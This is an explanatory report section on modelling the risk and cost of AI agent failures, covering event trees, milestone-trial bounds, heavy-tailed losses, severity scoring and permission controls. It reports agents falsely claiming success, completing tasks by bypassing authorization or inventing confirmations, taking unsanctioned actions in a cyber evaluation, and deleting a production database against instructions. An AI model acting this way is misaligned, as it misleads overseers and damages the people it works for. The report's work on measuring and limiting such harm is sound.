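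For each selected task, experts estimate how likely an attacker is to complete the step using an AI model that can solve that task but nothing harder. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them. Interpolating between the estimates for the five tasks produces a curve that maps benchmark performance to the probability of completing the step.

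The "hardest task" here is one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten, while mostly failing at anything harder. On METR's scale, the first condition corresponds to the 90% horizon, which is 18 minutes for Opus 4.6, and the second to roughly the 50% horizon, which is twelve hours. The question makes sense only if these two lengths are close, but they differ by a factor of 40. Entering twelve hours as the "hardest task" would overstate what the agent does reliably, while entering 18 minutes would leave out many longer tasks that it often completes. When an agent's success rates fall this gradually as tasks get longer, it would be better to ask the experts about the success rates themselves.

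If an attacker has to complete every step, the chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. If any one of several routes is enough, the chance of success is one minus the product of their failure probabilities. In an invented example, an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If installing the malicious code then works half the time, the whole attack succeeds 22% of the time.

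Murray and colleagues represent each expert's uncertainty about a probability as a beta distribution and combine the distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each repetition takes all of its values from one randomly chosen expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one step will probably be pessimistic about others, so mixing experts within a repetition would average out the differences between them and make the range too narrow.

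There is little evidence on whether the resulting probabilities are accurate. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve estimates that an expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. He could therefore spot planted errors, but this does not show that the other nine estimates were right. The researchers also acknowledge that they do not model some likely dependencies, such as more attackers joining in when success becomes more likely. Their ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so the ranges probably underestimate total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

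### Chains of steps and trials with no successes

An agent may fail every trial of the most dangerous tasks. Evaluators often split such a task into milestones and run the agent several times from the start of each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that how much reassurance a record without a single success provides depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

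The example uses a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Forty failures in a row are still compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success probability of 8.8% at every milestone, because 0.912^40 is 2.5%. A deployed agent may make many attempts, each a single try at one milestone. The aim is to find how many attempts it can make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

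If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of that at any given point is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts, a run of four can start in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × 0.088^4

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation extends the limit to 185.

If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, in any of its attempts, and the limit is 10 attempts. The same forty failures give a limit more than 16 times higher under the first rule than under this one.

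The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 trials without a success if failures erase all progress, and 16 million if they erase none. An attacker who keeps a stolen password after a failed attempt is closer to the second case. Modelers should therefore state what progress survives a failure before they use such a bound.

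The bound also assumes that, at every point in the deployment, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than it was from the evaluators' prepared starting points. The trials do not test this assumption. The agent may adapt and remember earlier attempts, as long as this does not raise its chances above that level. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

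A hidden common cause can break the assumption that milestones are independent. If 10% of targets have a weakness that lets the agent through every milestone, and the agent always fails on the rest, tests on fresh targets would give a success probability of 10% at each milestone. Multiplying the probabilities for two milestones gives 1%, but the true chance of passing both is 10%. GPT-5 shows a similar all-or-nothing pattern on many tasks near its horizon. Evaluators should therefore run the agent through at least some complete chains on varied targets before relying on a product of step probabilities.

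## Accounting for how much harm each failure does

The event tree for the maintenance company has a single failure branch, so every failed ticket has the same chance of getting past the reviewer and the same $5,000 cost. Real failures vary far more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks, and so get the same pass-or-fail score. When the first agent fails, it misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, and someone corrects it in seconds. When the second fails, it permanently deletes documents from a shared drive and overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

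An agent gets the same score whether it stops and says it is stuck or returns a plausible wrong answer. A run also counts as a success if the agent completes its task but does damage on the way.

### Splitting the branches

The company can split the failure branch into three. In a *reported failure*, the agent stops and says so, or visibly produces nothing. An *unnoticed error* is a wrong result that looks finished. A *harmful action* damages something beyond the task, for example by deleting data or sending money to the wrong account. An agent can take a harmful action and still complete its task, so the success branch needs a harmful-action branch too.

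```
Agent receives a ticket (1,000 a year)
├── completes the task (89.7%)
│   ├── no damage (99.8%) ............... no loss
│   └── harmful action (0.2%) ........... $20,000
└── fails the task (10.3%)
    ├── reported failure (24%) .......... someone does the work, $100
    ├── unnoticed error (74%)
    │   ├── reviewer catches it (90%) ... someone redoes the work, $100
    │   └── reviewer misses it (10%) .... faulty change goes live, $5,000
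    └── harmful action (2%) ............. $20,000
```

The costs and the rates of harmful action are invented. The split between reported failures and unnoticed errors roughly follows Wang and colleagues, who found that 72 of 95 failed runs ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. Harmful actions have no reviewer branch because they take effect before the agent has a finished change to review.

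The expected loss is now about $125,000 a year, up from $51,600. Harmful actions occur in fewer than 4 of the 1,000 runs but account for 62% of the loss. Nearly half of the loss from harmful actions comes from runs that completed the task, because successes are much more common than failures.

The company needs its own figure for unnoticed errors, because the rate varies widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents in simulated customer-service tasks claimed success in 3% to 48% of their failed runs, depending on the domain. In another benchmark, the figure was 76% among coding agents that explicitly reported whether they had succeeded. With the same p, reported failures and unnoticed errors together would cost the company about $12,000 a year if 3% of its failures were unnoticed errors, and $34,000 if 48% were.

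Using a second language model to spot false claims of success does not work well. The best judge in that study scored 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the agent's claim with the state of the system is safer. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades each run twice, once for success and once for failure modes such as a repeated write that takes effect twice. The second grade is based on the final databases, the agent's messages, and the log of its calls to other software.

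The company could grade its 60-ticket trial in the same way. Twelve failures would give a rough idea of what share are unnoticed errors, but the trial is much too small to measure the rate of harmful actions. To support a rate below 0.2%, the company would need about 1,500 independent runs without a harmful action.

### Harm in runs that succeed

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs where an agent completes its task by bypassing authorization, inventing a confirmation or giving the user the wrong policy. These runs get full scores on ordinary benchmarks.

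*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often success and damage coincide, using 11 models and 201 office-style tasks. Agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Both happened in 11.4% of runs, so three quarters of the damaging runs would count as successes if only the goal were checked. Ambiguous tasks explain much of this overlap. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal also caused damage.

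At that rate, the maintenance company would have about 37 successes a year that also cause damage, in addition to its 103 failures. The benchmark deliberately includes traps, so the rate on ordinary tickets is probably lower. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) is even less like a normal workload, because its coding tasks were selected to provoke unintended harm. Leading agents completed over 95% of them, but only 37% without doing harm. Agents can therefore have a high success rate and still do a lot of damage, but this result doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

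Counting broken rules is a poor way to measure harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for procedural violations in customer-service runs with perfect scores. In 449 of the 723 violations it recorded, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but does the company no harm.

Rates of harmful action need to be measured separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber evaluation, which no success curve could have predicted.

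### When longer tasks cost more

The cost of a failure can also depend on the length of the task. With N demands a year and a share wᵢ of them at human time tᵢ, the expected yearly loss is

N · Σ wᵢ · [(1 − S(tᵢ)) · c(tᵢ) + S(tᵢ) · a(tᵢ) · d(tᵢ)]

Here c(t) is the average harm from a failure on a task of length t, taken over the three kinds of failure, a(t) is the chance that a successful run does harm, and d(t) is the average size of that harm. If a is zero and c does not depend on length, the formula reduces to the number of demands times p times c.

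The table applies the first half of the formula to the running example. It compares each task length's share of failures with its share of expected loss, assuming the harm from a failure grows either with the square root of task length or in proportion to it.

| Human time | Share of failures | Share of loss, square root | Share of loss, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 29% | 8% | 2% |
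| 30 minutes | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 65% | 86% |

If the harm from a failure is proportional to the task's length, the four-hour tasks account for a third of the failures but about 86% of the expected loss. Not giving the agent those tasks would therefore remove most of the expected loss.

Using a single cost for all failures can be badly wrong in this situation. Suppose a fault that goes live costs $5,000 for a ticket of average length, 36 minutes, and therefore about $700 for a five-minute ticket and $33,000 for a four-hour one. Using $5,000 for every fault in the original tree gives an annual loss of $51,600, but adding up the losses by length gives $133,000. To get the right total from a single cost, the company would have to average over past faults, which occur more often in long tickets, instead of over all tickets.

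When the harm from a failure is proportional to the task's length, the choice of slope also matters less. Using the common slope instead of Claude Opus 4.6's own lowers the predicted number of failures by 29% but the expected loss by only 3%, because the two curves give nearly the same failure rate for four-hour tasks. An error in that rate, however, carries over almost entirely into the expected loss.

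It is reasonable to assume that harm is proportional to task length when a failure only wastes work, since a failed four-hour ticket takes longer to redo than a failed five-minute one. The assumption doesn't suit harmful actions. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A command like that takes seconds no matter how long the whole task is, and the damage depends on what the agent can access.

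### Scoring severity separately

Rabanser and colleagues score severity separately from success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then searched the transcripts for violations such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity.

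GPT-4o also rated the severity of each error from 0 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings into three weights: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst error. The safety score combines how often violations occur with how severe they are on average:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Recent leading models broke the rules much less often than earlier ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. In the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers warn that even a few could rule out a high-stakes deployment.

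In their review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) also measure risk as violation probability times expected severity. They add recoverability as a separate dimension, which covers whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and how long that takes.

The product has the same form as a path through the event tree, but its weights can't replace costs. The worst error counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas a harmful action in the maintenance tree costs 200 times as much as a reported failure. An agent that commits a trivial violation in 4% of tasks also gets the same score, 0.99, as one that causes a disaster in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures would hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average, so it can hide them too.

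The company can borrow the method of checking transcripts against a list of rules, but it has to estimate for itself how much harm each violation does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity by four criteria that would help: how far the harm could spread, whether it can be reversed, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the problem before harm occurred. The paper's ratings are illustrative judgements, so they should not go into a risk model.

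### Why an average loss can mislead

Losses are *heavy-tailed* when rare, very large ones make up much of the total. An average of past losses is then unreliable, because it depends on whether the record happens to include one of the large ones.

Suppose 99% of the company's harmful actions cost $10,000 and 1% cost $1.01 million. The average is still $20,000, as in the tree. With about four harmful actions a year, the company should expect a million-dollar loss roughly once in 26 years. A five-year record would contain about 19 harmful actions. There is an 82% chance that it would include no million-dollar loss, and the average would then be $10,000, half the true value. If the record included one, the average would be about $63,000, roughly three times the true value.

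Risk modellers often describe heavy tails with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (x₀/x)^α. Here x₀ is the smallest loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. For α above 1, the average loss is x₀ · α/(α − 1). This is 3 times the smallest loss at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 1.1, so an error of 0.4 in α can change the expected loss almost fourfold. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite, so the average of past losses doesn't converge as more losses are recorded.

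Pan and colleagues state that heavy-tailed severity is common among AI agents but give no data. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) provides some evidence from language models' answers. It graded the errors of 21 open-weight models on a nine-level scale and fitted their severity with a law seismologists use for earthquakes. Models with the same accuracy could differ tenfold in their rate of catastrophic errors, and larger models could be more accurate overall but have a worse severity tail among their remaining errors. The fitted tails should not be used for agents' actions, because a wrong statement does a different kind of harm from an action such as deleting a database.

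The company should report the chance of a loss it could not absorb alongside the expected loss. In the example, the chance of at least one million-dollar loss in a year is about 4%, which is more useful for deciding whether to deploy the agent than the $20,000 average. The event tree should give losses of that size their own branch. The company can also limit the largest losses directly. If the agent needs a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500, no refund it issues alone can cost more than that, whatever the value of α.

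### Detection, reversibility and permissions

A limit like that changes the severity of failures without making the agent any better at its tasks. In the maintenance tree, suppose better backups reduce the cost of a harmful action from $20,000 to $2,000. The expected loss falls from $125,000 to $55,000 a year, while p stays at 10.3%. Without backups, halving p would leave the loss at $82,000, and an agent that never failed a ticket would still cause $40,000 of harm a year during its successful runs.

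The same reasoning applies to single actions. A web search and a bank transfer may each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the search is easy to repeat and the transfer may be irreversible. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a control layer that accounts for this difference. For each action the agent proposes, the layer can let it run, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or ask a person for approval.

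When the layer concentrated on the actions most likely to fail, 14.8% of runs had a seriously harmful side effect. When it also accounted for each action's consequences and reversibility, the share fell to 7.0% with the same amount of computation. The task success rate fell only slightly, from 48.8% to 47.0%. A version that could only verify actions had a harm rate of 15.5%, so most of the benefit came from matching the check to the action.

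A simpler rule that ranked actions by failure probability times consequence lowered the harm rate to 5.8% but sent 45% more actions to a person. These results compare ways of allocating checks and do not predict how much harm a real deployment would avoid. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works. For example, they assumed that human approval prevents 96% of failures.

Detecting a failure helps only if someone responds effectively. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully corrected it. Typically the agent changed its next step but kept the false belief behind the error. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

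Claude annotated those runs, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand. Nearly all the runs took place in test environments where the agent did not interact with any outside system. Restoring an agent's memory cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so the proportion of recoverable failures may be lower in a live deployment.

Permissions work earlier, by preventing the action. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. A separate program that the agent cannot switch off should check each action before it takes effect. If the maintenance agent never needs to delete data, removing that permission eliminates the deletion branch without changing the success curve. If some tickets require deletion, the agent will fail them, and the company has to measure the success rate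 again.

### Whether better agents do less harm

Better agents fail less often, so they plausibly do less harm when their tasks and permissions stay fixed. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results for older models. On average, the models recognised the danger in 78% of cases but behaved safely in only 13%, and the gap was no smaller for more capable models. Most of those models date from 2024, and the researchers built the tests from runs that had already gone wrong, so the 13% is a poor estimate of how often current agents behave safely in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues' results are a better guide to recent models.

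The stronger reply is that people give better agents longer tasks and wider access. As before, doubling the 50% horizon leaves p at 10.3% if the tasks also double in length. But if the loss from each failure is proportional to task length, the expected loss doubles compared with the old model, and a company that tracked only its failure rate would see no change. If the tasks stayed the same, the expected loss would fall by 26%, but making them 23% longer would cancel that reduction.

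Removing human checks can have a larger effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. In the company's original tree, the reviewer stops nine in ten faults. Without the reviewer, the agent's failure probability would have to fall from 10.3% to about 1% to keep the expected loss the same.

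There seems to be little published data on how quickly companies widen agents' access, so the size of this effect is unclear. The company can still calculate the effect before each change by putting the new model's curve, the new task lengths and the new permissions into the formula together.
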